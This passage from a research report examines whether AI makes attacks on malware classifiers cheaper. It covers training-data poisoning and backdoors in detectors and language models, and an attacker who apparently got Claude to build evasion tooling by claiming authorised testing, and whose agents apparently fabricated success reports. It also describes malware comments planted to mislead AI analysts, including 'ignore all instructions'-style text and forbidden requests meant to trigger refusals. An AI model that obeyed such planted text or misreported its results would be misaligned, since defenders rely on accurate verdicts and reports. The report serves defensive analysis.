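The same study tested a filter made of three models that had to agree before a file could enter the training data. The filter removed 95.6% of the most heavily altered files, but let through only 84.5% of the clean ones. Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate that about 560,000 new malware samples appear every day. If the filter rejected 15.5% of those, somebody would have to check or throw away about 87,000 files a day.

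Wrong labels did far more damage in another experiment. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) made mislabelled malware 0.5% of a classifier's training data, and the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

In both experiments the researchers supplied the wrong labels, but a real attacker needs a source for them. The obvious source is antivirus engines, because many people who build malware classifiers treat the engines' verdicts as the truth. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that makes small changes to a file to reverse an engine's verdict. The program uses no language model, and its queries took an average of two seconds per malware file, so ordinary automation had already made this step fast.

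They then trained eight research detectors on labels from 13 antivirus engines. With 100 poisoned files for each of 60 target programs, the detectors misclassified 92% of the targets on average, and with five files per target, 56%. The study reports that the attack needs 0.06% of the training data, which is the figure for one target. Attacking all 60 took 3.7%.

On VirusTotal itself, the attack could make harmless software look malicious, but it could not make malware look harmless, which is what most criminals would want. No engine had flagged the 30 harmless files before the changes, and an average of 26 did afterwards. Dataset builders commonly label a file malicious once about ten engines flag it. For 30 malicious files, the average fell from 52 engines to 29, so the same builders would still have labelled them malicious. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* argues that covering more engines might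 make malware pass as harmless, but did not test this.

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Trust Under Siege* (2026), found a similar weakness in Android malware detection. When mislabelled harmless apps made up 1% of the training data, detectors performed 15% worse at settings that allow few false alarms. Mislabelling 0.015% of the training data was enough to make a detector flag one particular harmless app. That is at most about six apps, since the whole dataset had about 40,000 samples.

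Neither study put its files through a real company's collection process. Lan and colleagues also don't assume that antivirus vendors retrain their main engines on files from VirusTotal. The poisoning would likely affect people who build new classifiers from the engines' verdicts. A criminal who fooled one of those classifiers might still face an unchanged antivirus program on the victim's computer.

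An attacker can also poison training data without false labels. In the toy phishing detector, adding many long, harmless pages, all correctly labelled, would strengthen the link between length and harmlessness. A backdoor works in much the same way but uses a rare pattern, which the attacker later puts into malware. In the experiment by Dolejš and colleagues, results stayed stable when the labels were correct, but those files were malware, and correctly labelled malware teaches a detector to catch more of it.

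*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) identifies shared sample feeds as a possible way to get poisoned files into training data. A backdoor may not require a copy of the target model. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) reports a test on Android apps in which a backdoor beat the classifier more than 99% of the time, whichever of three stand-in models was used to design it. Backdoors are the most promising route for a criminal who wants malware to go undetected, but they take more expertise than flooding a website with files. The researchers also inserted the poison into the training data themselves.

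### The price of a place in the data

Most poisoning research before 2023 assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could do so. Many large image datasets are only lists of web links, and some of the linked domains had expired, so anyone could buy those domains and replace the images. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets, which had about 400 million and 700 million images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they studied.

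Buying a web address takes very little skill, yet Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a dataset of this size. This counts against the premise that a lack of skill is the main thing stopping attackers, at least for poisoning, though criminals may simply have had nothing to gain from a worse image model. The prices are also out of date, because the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added checks for altered pictures after the researchers warned them. Attackers could never buy comparable access to the training data of a security company that collects its own malware.

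The other obstacle is the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. Researchers had usually expressed this as a percentage of the training data, which made very large models look safe. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number needed grows with the amount of training data. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

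For models of every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference when the researchers poisoned a later stage of training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests.

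A person could write 250 documents without AI, so producing the poisoned text was never much of an obstacle to this attack. Souly and colleagues also say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They put the documents into the training data themselves and didn't test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor.

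*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an AI agent to automate data poisoning. The agent chose a trigger phrase, wrote the poisoned examples, revised any that looked suspicious, and trained the target model on them. With 200 examples, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, but those examples made up 20% of the training data, a share few outsiders could hope to control. Older methods with handmade triggers did about as well, and in one comparison the best of them did slightly better on all three open models. The agent saved labour and produced more natural-looking examples, which might help them get past a filter. It didn't have to get the examples into anyone else's data, because it trained the model itself.

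### A burst of ransomware on VirusTotal

*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US research organisation MITRE, describes a real case of suspected poisoning. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that somebody had uploaded many samples of it to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples' code was 74% to 98% similar, and all had the same creation time. Somebody had used a ready-made program to turn one original into many mutated copies. Most of the copies wouldn't run, but several antivirus vendors began classifying them as that ransomware.

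This is good evidence that, at least six years ago, someone could fill a shared collection with machine-made files without a language model, and that vendors would label them. MITRE goes further and states that the mutants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to identify the ransomware. But MITRE reports no effect on any model, names no attacker and cites no source. The entry doesn't establish that anyone retrained a classifier on the files, or that whoever uploaded them wanted that to happen. Someone testing the mutation program on VirusTotal to see which versions the engines caught would have left the same traces.

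If it was deliberate poisoning, its purpose is unclear. The vendors labelled the mutants as ransomware, so a classifier trained on them should have become more suspicious of that family. It might also have learned to flag broken but harmless files, which would annoy the vendors' customers without helping the criminal much.

PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, a third-party copy of part of MITRE's catalogue, lists only one other real poisoning incident. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users sent it abuse until it began to produce similar abuse, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. The attackers needed no optimization or special access, and they could read Tay's replies as they went. Outsiders have none of these advantages when a company retrains a malware detector in private.

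### Nightshade

Artists have had an optimized poisoning attack in the form of a simple program since January 2024. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, at the University of Chicago, wanted to help artists whose work companies were using to train image generators without permission. Nightshade changes a picture of a dog, for example, so slightly that people still see the same dog, but an image generator processes it as if it were a cat. It does this by searching for the change $\delta$ that solves

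$$\min_{\delta} D\left(F(x+\delta), F(x^a)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert < p$$

Here $x$ is the artist's picture, $x^a$ is a picture of a cat, $F$ turns pictures into features, $D$ measures how far apart two sets of features are, and $p$ limits how visible the change can be. A generator that trains on enough of these altered pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs, even if the artist doesn't know how the method works.

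The program took an average of 94 seconds per picture on one graphics card, and about 100 pictures were enough to corrupt a subject such as "dog", so an attack took less than three hours of computing. A cruder attack that paired pictures with the wrong captions needed between 500 and 1,000 pictures.

These numbers come from models that the researchers trained or updated themselves. For three of the four, they started with an existing generator and added 100,000 new pictures, so 100 poisoned ones made up 0.1% of the new data. They needed about 2% as many poisoned pictures as there were clean pictures of related subjects, so the number grew with the clean data. Souly and colleagues found a fixed number instead, probably because ordinary text never contains a made-up trigger phrase and so doesn't compete with the poisoned examples, whereas an image generator trains on many real pictures of dogs.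 By the same reasoning, a malware backdoor that relies on a rare pattern might need only a fixed number of files, while making a detector miss a common ransomware family would take more files as the vendor's collection grew.

Nightshade clearly succeeded in spreading an optimized attack. Early downloads reached 250,000 in five days (University of Chicago, *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days*, 2024). The same team's earlier program, Glaze, which protects an artist's style from imitation, has reached almost seven million downloads, according to the University of Chicago Magazine.

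There seems to be no published evidence that Nightshade has damaged an image generator in public use. People who download Nightshade don't necessarily use it to poison pictures, and Shan and colleagues expected that companies would never collect many poisoned pictures. But a company whose generator had got worse might not know why, and would have little reason to announce it.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a countermeasure that detects the changes Nightshade or Glaze makes to a picture, estimates them and subtracts them. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that people could still imitate the style of artists who used Glaze, and that a new version of the program was no better. That study tested Glaze rather than Nightshade, but both programs depend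 on small changes that have to survive any processing a company does before training.

Poisoners are at a disadvantage because they have to move first. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards. An artist can't add a better version of the poison to a picture that a company copied last year. A popular poisoning program also makes the defender's job easier, since everyone who uses it leaves similar changes to look for.

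### Artists and criminals

Nightshade supports the idea that software can remove the need for skill, but its users differ from criminals in their access and aims. They can already get poisoned pictures into training data because companies take their work, which is what they object to. They are going to publish the pictures anyway, so poisoning them takes only some extra computing time, and nobody will close their accounts for it.

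Artists can also benefit even if no attack succeeds, because a company that fears poisoned images may stop taking pictures without permission. Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade as such a deterrent. Artists can share the work as well as the benefit, since many small attacks on different subjects can together leave an image generator unable to draw anything properly.

A ransomware gang needs its own files to get past a detector on a date it can plan for, and it gains little if the detector only becomes worse at recognising other gangs' files. Waiting months for poisoning to produce an uncertain result makes little sense when, in tests by Yuan and colleagues, a cheap AI agent could often get malicious code past an antivirus product in about 15 minutes. Automation makes both methods cheaper, but a gang that poisons training data must still wait for another company to retrain its detector.

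Extortionists and saboteurs have more in common with the artists. An extortionist could threaten to make a software company's product look like malware, and attacks in that direction have worked on VirusTotal. If the company believed the threat, the extortionist might get paid without poisoning anything. There seems to be no recorded case of this.

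## What attackers have been seen doing with AI

By late 2026, security companies had caught many attackers using AI, mostly to write malicious code or to speed up intrusions. None of the main published accounts clearly shows anyone running an optimized attack on a security classifier. The closest case is a laboratory linked to ransomware attacks, where AI agents tested malware against endpoint detection products. Other attackers have begun planting text in malware to mislead the AI models that analyze it, an attack that requires no optimization.

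### AI-linked malware on customers' computers

Researchers have collected far more AI-linked malware than they have found on victims' computers. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 malicious files with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on computers running the endpoint detection product from Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company. A second search, of files that customers' firewalls and computers had sent in for analysis, found 15 to 20.

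Most of the rest were not meant for use against victims. Some were demonstrations, including ransomware that demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover money. Security teams had uploaded others to test their own defences. A third group was ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product as bait. Unit 42's search was broad enough to include cryptocurrency miners whose only link with AI was the word "ChatGPT" in the filename.

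The survey came out on 25 August 2026, but its endpoint records cover only December 2024 to June 2025, and its records of files sent for analysis also stop in June 2025. Neither set could include malware that criminals first used after that date, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the 405 files were newer. Unit 42 concludes that malware authors "have not to date succeeded" in using AI to get past defended systems. That conclusion is too strong for data more than a year old, especially since cheap agents were regularly getting loaders past antivirus products in laboratory tests by September 2026.

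The 12 files belonged to five kinds of malware:

| Malware | Files | Connection with AI | How it avoided suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several research groups think a language model wrote part of it | Switched off Windows Defender |
| Fake recipe app | 1 | Unit 42 classes it as a fake AI application | Carried a company's digital signature |
| Oyster, a remote-control program | 1 | Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write this kind of installer | Posed as a signed Dropbox installer |
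| Rhadamanthys, a password stealer | 1 | Arrived through an earlier stage that used AI | Not described |
| A malicious Windows component | 1 | Arrived alongside AI-themed bait | Posed as part of a security program |

(Unit 42's text counts seven FunkSec files, but its list has eight, which is the number that makes the total 12.)

Nothing in Unit 42's descriptions suggests an optimized attack. An attacker who switches off a detector doesn't need to evade it. The recipe app's signature made the file look less suspicious in the first scan, so it had some of the effect of an evasion attack, but getting a file signed requires no knowledge of the classifier. The product still detected the app, partly because hardly any other software in the affected organisations came from the same signer.

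The number of files is also a poor measure of the number of attacks. The recipe app was one file out of 405, but it reached more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts.

Arctic Wolf reported that 39% of the 22,331 files in its collection had no detections from signature-based antivirus when the company collected them. Signatures match patterns from malware that somebody has already analysed, so they often miss newly written files. The 39% is therefore good evidence that many of the files were new, but it doesn't show that their makers had tried to evade detection.

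Some of the files didn't work. Several tried to load a well-known Windows hacking program as if it were a Python library, and crashed before doing any harm. There is little reason for an antivirus engine to flag a script that can't do anything. Arctic Wolf's selection method probably brought in many beginners' experiments. About 30% of the matches came from a rule that looked for emoji in Windows batch scripts, because language models often add emoji to code.

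Arctic Wolf also tested a subset of the malware in its laboratory, and its own machine-learning product blocked "the majority" of the samples before they could start. If that holds for the whole collection, classifiers were catching files that signatures missed, the opposite of what attacks optimized to evade classifiers would produce. But the company sells the product and gave no percentage.

One group of files in the collection is relevant to evasion. Turkish-speaking developers had used AI to build tools for testing malware against antivirus programs, one module at a time. Arctic Wolf rates the developers' ability as medium and doesn't report that the tools searched for anything automatically.

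The company could tie only 1.4% of the files to known attackers, and it attributes the great majority to unknown or less skilled ones. But failing to identify who wrote a file isn't evidence that they lacked skill.

### Malware that rewrites or pads itself

In June 2025 Google found a program that tried to use a language model to disguise itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the program, PROMPTFLUX, as a dropper, a program that installs other malware. It prompted Google's model Gemini for new code that would avoid antivirus detection. One version was meant to have its entire source code rewritten every hour.

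PROMPTFLUX's developer had disabled the function that would have replaced its old code with new code, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise anyone's computer. The program also depended on a commercial model, so Google could shut down the accounts and other assets behind it.

Even if PROMPTFLUX had been finished, its attack would not have been optimized, because it rewrote its code without any feedback on whether a detector had flagged the previous version. Google thinks it was probably meant to evade signature matching, and frequent rewriting might well work against that. But a classifier that evaluates programs by their behavior or code structure could give every version much the same score.

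Google saw Russian government hackers use a program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program used a language model to generate commands for collecting documents, in place of a few lines of code that a programmer could have written in advance. The AI-using malware that Google saw in live operations did not rewrite itself.

By May 2026 attackers were using AI for another kind of disguise, padding malware with large amounts of harmless code that did nothing useful. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two such malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that Russia-linked intruders had used against Ukrainian organisations. LONGSTREAM checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time. In CANFAIL, comments apparently left by the language model marked which blocks of code were unused.

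CyberScoop reported a similar case from the security company ReliaQuest, in which a credential stealer called DeepLoad hid its working code under thousands of meaningless variable assignments. ReliaQuest thought AI had probably done much of the work.

This padding resembles the extra text in the toy phishing example, and it could lower a real classifier's score in the same way. But the phisher in that example used the weights to choose the change, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the attackers had measured a detector's response. Asking a model for a lot of boring code would produce the same files. The padding may also have been meant for human analysts, who have to read it.

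### Intrusions with AI help

Some attackers take little care with the scripts AI writes for them. The security company Huntress recovered one such script from a break-in on 3 June 2026 and described it in *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*. An intruder logged into a company's server with a stolen password and within minutes ran the script, which listed the network's users and computers. It tried five ways of finding one central server and still contained an example server name that the language model had made up as a placeholder. It also produced a neatly formatted web page about the stolen information, though the intruder had probably never asked for one.

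The script was new, so no existing signature would have matched it. But Huntress calls it noisy, and the intruder made no effort to hide what the script was doing. About half an hour later, the intruder deployed a legitimate copying tool that thieves often use to take data. Nobody optimized anything against a classifier. The intruder had little reason to, because they already had a valid password and were in a hurry.

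Some criminals have used AI for more difficult work. Google's May 2026 report describes a group of prominent criminals who planned to attack many organisations through a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration program. The flaw let anyone with a valid password get round the second login check. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the code to exploit it. Google also thinks it may have stopped the attack by discovering the plan.

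This case suggests that criminals will use AI for sophisticated work when the reward is large enough, rather than always settling for the simplest method. Finding an unknown flaw used to take real expertise, and a flaw that gives access to many organisations' systems is clearly valuable.

Attacks by AI agents became common only in autumn 2026. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in its warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The warning concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", packages that let AI agents carry out many steps of an intrusion. Developers originally made them for authorised security testing.

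*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes Artex as the most prominent framework. Attackers had reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The NCSC said such frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and typical examples were a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection between programs.

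The NCSC also found the frameworks noisy and easy to detect, so the attackers were evidently not putting much effort into evasion, let alone optimizing against a classifier. They could be noisy without being caught where nobody was monitoring the victim's systems. The agency warned that future frameworks might prioritize stealth more. An attacker who already has an agent that learns from failure would need to change little to have it learn to evade a detector.

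The rise is good evidence that packaged AI tools spread quickly once they work. Attack toolkits for machine learning had been free for a decade without any recorded criminal use, whereas criminals took up the intrusion frameworks after they were used in security testing, and a national warning followed. The difference may be that an intrusion framework gives criminals something they can use directly, such as access to a company's files, while a classifier attack produces an altered file that they still have to get to a victim and make money from.

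### A test laboratory for malware

One attacker used AI to try to evade malware detectors. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes the attacker's virtual machines, or simulated computers, for testing malware. One ran Sophos's endpoint detection product, another ran CrowdStrike's, and a third had none, for comparison. The attacker also tested against Microsoft Defender. Sophos linked the work to ransomware attacks and data theft. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) reports that the group was still active in several countries in June 2026.

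An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 coordinated the work and set rules for other agents, one of which tested the malware. The agents also had instructions to read security companies' research articles, pick out techniques, reproduce them in the laboratory and report the results. The resulting tool had nearly 80 modules, covering more than 70 evasion techniques. The attacker apparently got Claude to cooperate by presenting the project as authorised security testing.

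The attacker built a piece of malware, tested it, studied the result and revised it. This loop makes the laboratory the closest publicly reported case to a search guided by a detector's results. Still, Sophos describes people reviewing the results and deciding what to do next. The techniques were mostly other people's published ideas, and Sophos doesn't describe anyone making small changes and building on whichever helped. The targets were whole products with several kinds of check. The work looks more like well-organised trial and error than an optimized attack, though the two are hard to tell apart here. The same is true of the intruder in CyberScoop's earlier report, whose agents rebuilt malware whenever a security product flagged it.

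The results are also in doubt. The agents' reports described frequent failures at first and almost complete success after several rounds of revision, but the test output Sophos recovered didn't support this. Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, thought the models had probably made up some of what they reported. Sophos has an interest in saying that its product held up, and it doesn't claim that every technique failed. If Pilling is right, the episode shows why a beginner can't simply leave this work to agents. Someone who couldn't interpret the raw test output would have believed the reports.

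Sophos discovered the laboratory because an unfamiliar computer had joined a customer's account and was setting off alerts for malware in a folder called "test". The attacker had probably installed the customer's copy of the product, which then reported back to Sophos. So an attacker who runs a product on a private computer doesn't necessarily have private access to it. Each alert was a flagged query in the cost formula of Debenedetti and colleagues, and together the alerts exposed the entire project.

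An attacker could disconnect the test machine from the internet, but would then be testing against only part of the product. In Unit 42's account of the recipe app, the decisive verdict came from the company's servers after the customer's computer sent them the file. Those servers could still detect malware that a disconnected copy of the product missed.

### Text planted for AI analysts

Many companies now use language models to examine suspicious files, and some malware authors have started including text meant for those models. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), published by Cisco's security research group Talos, traces the practice through four malware families and 84 samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026.

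An analysis tool extracts a file's text and passes it to a language model with a question, such as whether the file is dangerous. The model receives both as text, so it may treat a sentence in the file as an instruction from the analyst. Attackers usually put the sentence in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program.

Adding a comment avoids a problem that defeated many entrants in the malware-evasion contests, because a comment can't stop the malware from working. The attacker therefore needs neither expert knowledge of the file format nor a separate test machine to check the result.

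The first of the four families was FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a two-line comment, addressed to any AI reading the file, that falsely describes the script as harmless. Google's November 2025 report listed FRUITSHELL as publicly available and in use in real operations. Over the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment in nine other scripts from at least four actors. None of these was a version of FRUITSHELL, so the actors had copied only the comment. Some of the scripts were simple, and at least one belonged to an advanced collection.

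The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of Talos's test runs. That is a good success rate for two lines of text, but the text also makes the file easier to catch. Fetterman points out that the model has to be able to read the text, so defenders can search for it too. Legitimate developers rarely have a reason to tell an AI not to examine their code, so the comment could draw attention to an otherwise unremarkable script.

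Defenders can also ask more than one model. Suppose that planted text fools each of three models 35% of the time, and that a company blocks a file if any of them objects. If the models' mistakes were independent, the file would pass with probability

$$0.35^3 \approx 0.04$$

or about 4%. Models from different companies may share the same weakness, in which case the true figure would be higher.

In August 2026 the security company ESET described a variation that it calls GuardBreaker, which the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had put in a script used against a target in Ukraine. The comment asks for dangerous information of a kind that AI models are trained to refuse, rather than claiming that the script is harmless. The attackers hope that the model will then refuse to look at the rest of the file. The request is about nuclear weapons, according to *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt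 in malware* (Markovic, 2026). In June, *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) had reported another malware developer doing much the same thing.

ESET calls GuardBreaker "a very simple attempt at prompt injection" and doesn't report that it stopped any scanner. A refusal from the language model lets the malware through if the company's system treats a missing answer as "nothing found", but leaves the attacker worse off if the system sends the file to a person. ESET advises companies to treat a missing answer as a reason for further checks, and never to let one language model alone decide that code is safe.

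ESET also mentions a malicious software package that repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times before its harmful code, apparently so that a model would reach the limit on how much text it can take in at once before it got to the code. This method also requires no search, because anyone who knows that models have such a limit could think of it.

### Cheap attacks or simple ones

These cases show that attackers will attack a model when doing so takes almost no effort. The planted text does nothing when the malware runs, and its only purpose is to mislead an AI that reads it. At least four actors copied it without any evidence that it would work against the companies they were attacking. This gives some support to the idea that attackers avoid machine-learning models because of the effort involved.

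However, this attack became easy because defenders installed models that read ordinary language, which a person can attack by typing a sentence, not because AI supplied attackers with skill. The spread of planted text is therefore very little evidence about whether automation will bring optimized attacks within reach, which depends on making it easier to attack models that can't be misled by a sentence.

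Once again, attackers targeting a model seem to have chosen a simple method. Planted comments are the same sort of trick as the phishers' blurred logos in July 2022, aimed at a newer kind of model. They take a few minutes to write, are easy for attackers to share and work some of the time.

That could change if defenders learned to ignore the simple comments. An attacker could then run a free language model at home as a stand-in and have an agent try thousands of wordings, keeping the most effective. This optimized attack would avoid most of the trouble of keeping malware working. Talos has seen the comments grow more elaborate over 18 months, but nothing in its account suggests that anyone has found the wording by automated search.

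UAC-0099 is also a poor guide to ordinary attackers, since it appears to spy for a state. The people who copied FRUITSHELL's comment may be more typical, but Fetterman doesn't identify them, and nine scripts in 15 months is not many.

### What the records miss

Field telemetry, the records that security products send back from the machines they protect, is least likely to capture attacks that work. Suppose attackers send 1,000 files with simple disguises and 1,000 optimized files, and a product catches 900 of the first kind and 100 of the second. Simple disguises would appear nine times as common in the company's alerts, although attackers had used both equally. If analysts recognised only one in ten of the caught optimized files as optimized, the apparent ratio would be 90 to one.

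Unit 42 partly avoided this problem by searching records of which files had been on customers' computers, as well as the alerts. But it searched by hash, a digital fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of a file changes, so it could find only exact copies of files that researchers already had. Malware that a language model had rewritten for each victim would have had a new hash every time, so the search was least likely to find the kind of malware that AI makes easiest to produce.

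There are also only 12 files, and Unit 42 doesn't report checking whether any of them was an optimized attack. Even if a check had found none, and the files were a random sample of the AI-linked malware on customers' computers, up to 22% of such malware could still be optimized at the 95% confidence level, since $0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$.

Finished malware rarely shows how its author made it. Huntress could identify a language model's work because the intruder had left a placeholder in the script, and Google relied on comments the model had written about its own code. An attacker who deletes such traces isn't counted as having used AI. The traces also don't show whether anyone searched for a way past a detector, because the failed versions normally stay on the attacker's computer.

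Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* shows that the evidence is seldom clear. The company reviewed 86 cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that its staff had tagged as involving AI, and found that only 34 were real malicious activity connected with AI. The others were harmless AI programming tools that had set off alerts, or cases that only contained an AI-related word. Sophos added four cases from other investigations, but thought attackers had used AI as a tool in only three of the resulting 38. Most of the rest involved criminals offering fake versions of AI products such as Claude.

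Only one of the three left a full record of how the malware was made. The attacker had developed a remote-control program in a public code repository, whose history listed contributions from both the attacker and a Claude account. Another was the test laboratory. In the third, Sophos suspected AI because the attacker's code included an explanation of every step and the ransomware made the strange mistake of encrypting its own ransom note, so the victim couldn't read the demand. The company calls this evidence circumstantial.

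Some attackers leave logs of their conversations with AI models on computers that investigators later examine. Cisco Talos studied such logs and found novices assembling malware full of errors, while more capable attackers used AI to speed up their research. Logs are much better evidence than finished code because they could show an attacker repeatedly testing changes against a detector. However, they come only from attackers who forgot to delete them, who are probably not the most careful ones.

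Nearly all of these findings come from companies that sell security products or services. Unit 42 reports that Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every sample that would otherwise have reached a customer. Arctic Wolf reports that signature-based antivirus missed 39% of its files and that its own machine-learning product caught most of those it tested. Huntress recommends watching for suspicious behaviour and sells a service that does so. Each company had a reason to publish findings that favoured its approach, though that doesn't make them false. Sophos's decision to discard 52 of its 86 cases is more persuasive, because a security company gains little by making a threat look smaller. The NCSC has no product to promote, but it depends on reports from organisations that noticed they were under attack.

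Security companies are more likely to find optimized attacks by looking for failed attempts than for finished malware. An attacker searching for a version that evades detection produces a series of similar files, and a connected security product may report many of them from the same machine. Sophos found an attacker's test laboratory through alerts of this kind. If the attacker searched on a disconnected copy of the product or on a stand-in model, the company would receive nothing until the malware was ready.

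## Cheaper alternatives and forecasts of adoption

Even if AI makes optimized attacks cheap, attackers can still choose other methods. Criminals make their money from the passwords, files or bank accounts that a classifier protects, not from beating the classifier itself, and there are often easier ways to reach those targets. AI is making many of these easier methods cheaper too, so whether attackers will come to prefer optimized attacks depends on how far the cost of each method falls and how well the simpler methods keep working.

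### Ways in that avoid the detector

An intruder with an employee's password can log in without sending anyone a malicious file, and one who finds an unpatched flaw in a company's web server may not need a password either. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), which covers September 2025 to August 2026, reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations started through a flaw in an internet-facing application, a remote-access service, a valid account or phishing. Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks* reports the same pattern across hundreds of the company's own investigations, in which attackers still relied on stolen credentials, phishing and known flaws.

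The 88% figure overstates how often attackers avoid encountering classifiers. A phishing email has to get through a filter, and a model that monitors accounts may flag a login from an unusual place. The figure also covers only how incidents began. An intruder who wants to run ransomware after logging in with a stolen password still has to get past the endpoint detection product, so the stolen password doesn't replace the evasion attack.

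AI is making break-ins much cheaper. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate weakness for a model to find. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had broken in on every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run cost about $50. Because every finished run succeeded, these medians are close to the full computing cost of a break-in.

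An ordinary attacker couldn't have obtained this result, because AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models this way. The test was also easier than a real attack in some respects. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* notes that the network was smaller than most companies' and that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network also had no security team watching for intruders, so AISI couldn't tell whether the models would have avoided detection.

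The test network had no security team, and the NCSC thinks attacks like these would probably be detectable on a real network. If breaking in costs $168 and detection is the main obstacle, intruders have more reason to spend money on evading detection than they did when breaking in was the hard part. Cheap break-ins therefore reduce some criminals' need for evasion attacks but increase other criminals' demand for them.

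### Paid disguise and private testing

Criminals who need to get malware past a detector can pay somebody to disguise it. This is called crypting, which the US Justice Department defines as "using software to make malware difficult for antivirus programs to detect". Related services show customers which antivirus programs would catch a particular file. VirusTotal does much the same for free, but it shares uploaded files with security companies, which a criminal testing service has no reason to do.

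On 27 May 2025 the Justice Department, working with Dutch and Finnish authorities, seized four web domains and a server belonging to a syndicate that offered both kinds of service. France, Germany, Denmark, Portugal and Ukraine also took part, The Hacker News (2025) reports. The testing service was AVCheck, and CyberScoop names two crypting services linked to it. According to The Record, the Dutch police called AVCheck one of the largest services of its kind used by criminals internationally and described crypting as an "essential step in deploying malware".

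If the Dutch police are right, criminals routinely bought ways to evade detection before AI agents could do the work. This seriously weakens the argument that cheap AI will lead ordinary criminals to use optimized attacks, because someone who can buy a disguised file has little reason to run a search to make one.

However, AVCheck gave its customers detectors' verdicts in private, which an optimized attack requires and attack toolkits never supplied. A customer who disguises a file, tests it, and builds on the version that sets off the fewest engines is already carrying out a crude search, which comes close to an optimized attack if the engines use machine learning. Accounts of the seizure give no indication of how many customers worked this way.

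These services also suggest how optimized attacks could spread without ordinary attackers choosing them, because only the seller needs the skill. A crypting service could use an AI agent to optimize disguised files against its own copies of antivirus products, then sell the files as before. Its customers might not notice or care that the method had changed.

### An invented comparison

Here is an invented example that uses the earlier formula, in which the return is the value of the successes minus the fixed cost and the cost of the attempts. A criminal makes 1,000 attempts at $1 each, and each success brings in $100. The optimized attack succeeds 10% of the time and costs $30,000 to set up, so it returns

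$$1{,}000 \times 0.10 \times \$100 - \$30{,}000 - 1{,}000 \times \$1 = -\$21{,}000$$

A simple method that succeeds half as often but costs only $500 to set up makes a profit. The lower half of the table shows what might happen if AI improved both methods.

| Method | Chance of success | Fixed cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized attack, no AI | 10% | $30,000 | −$21,000 |
| Simple method, no AI | 5% | $500 | $3,500 |
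| Optimized attack with AI | 10% | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| Simple method with AI | 9% | $100 | $7,900 |

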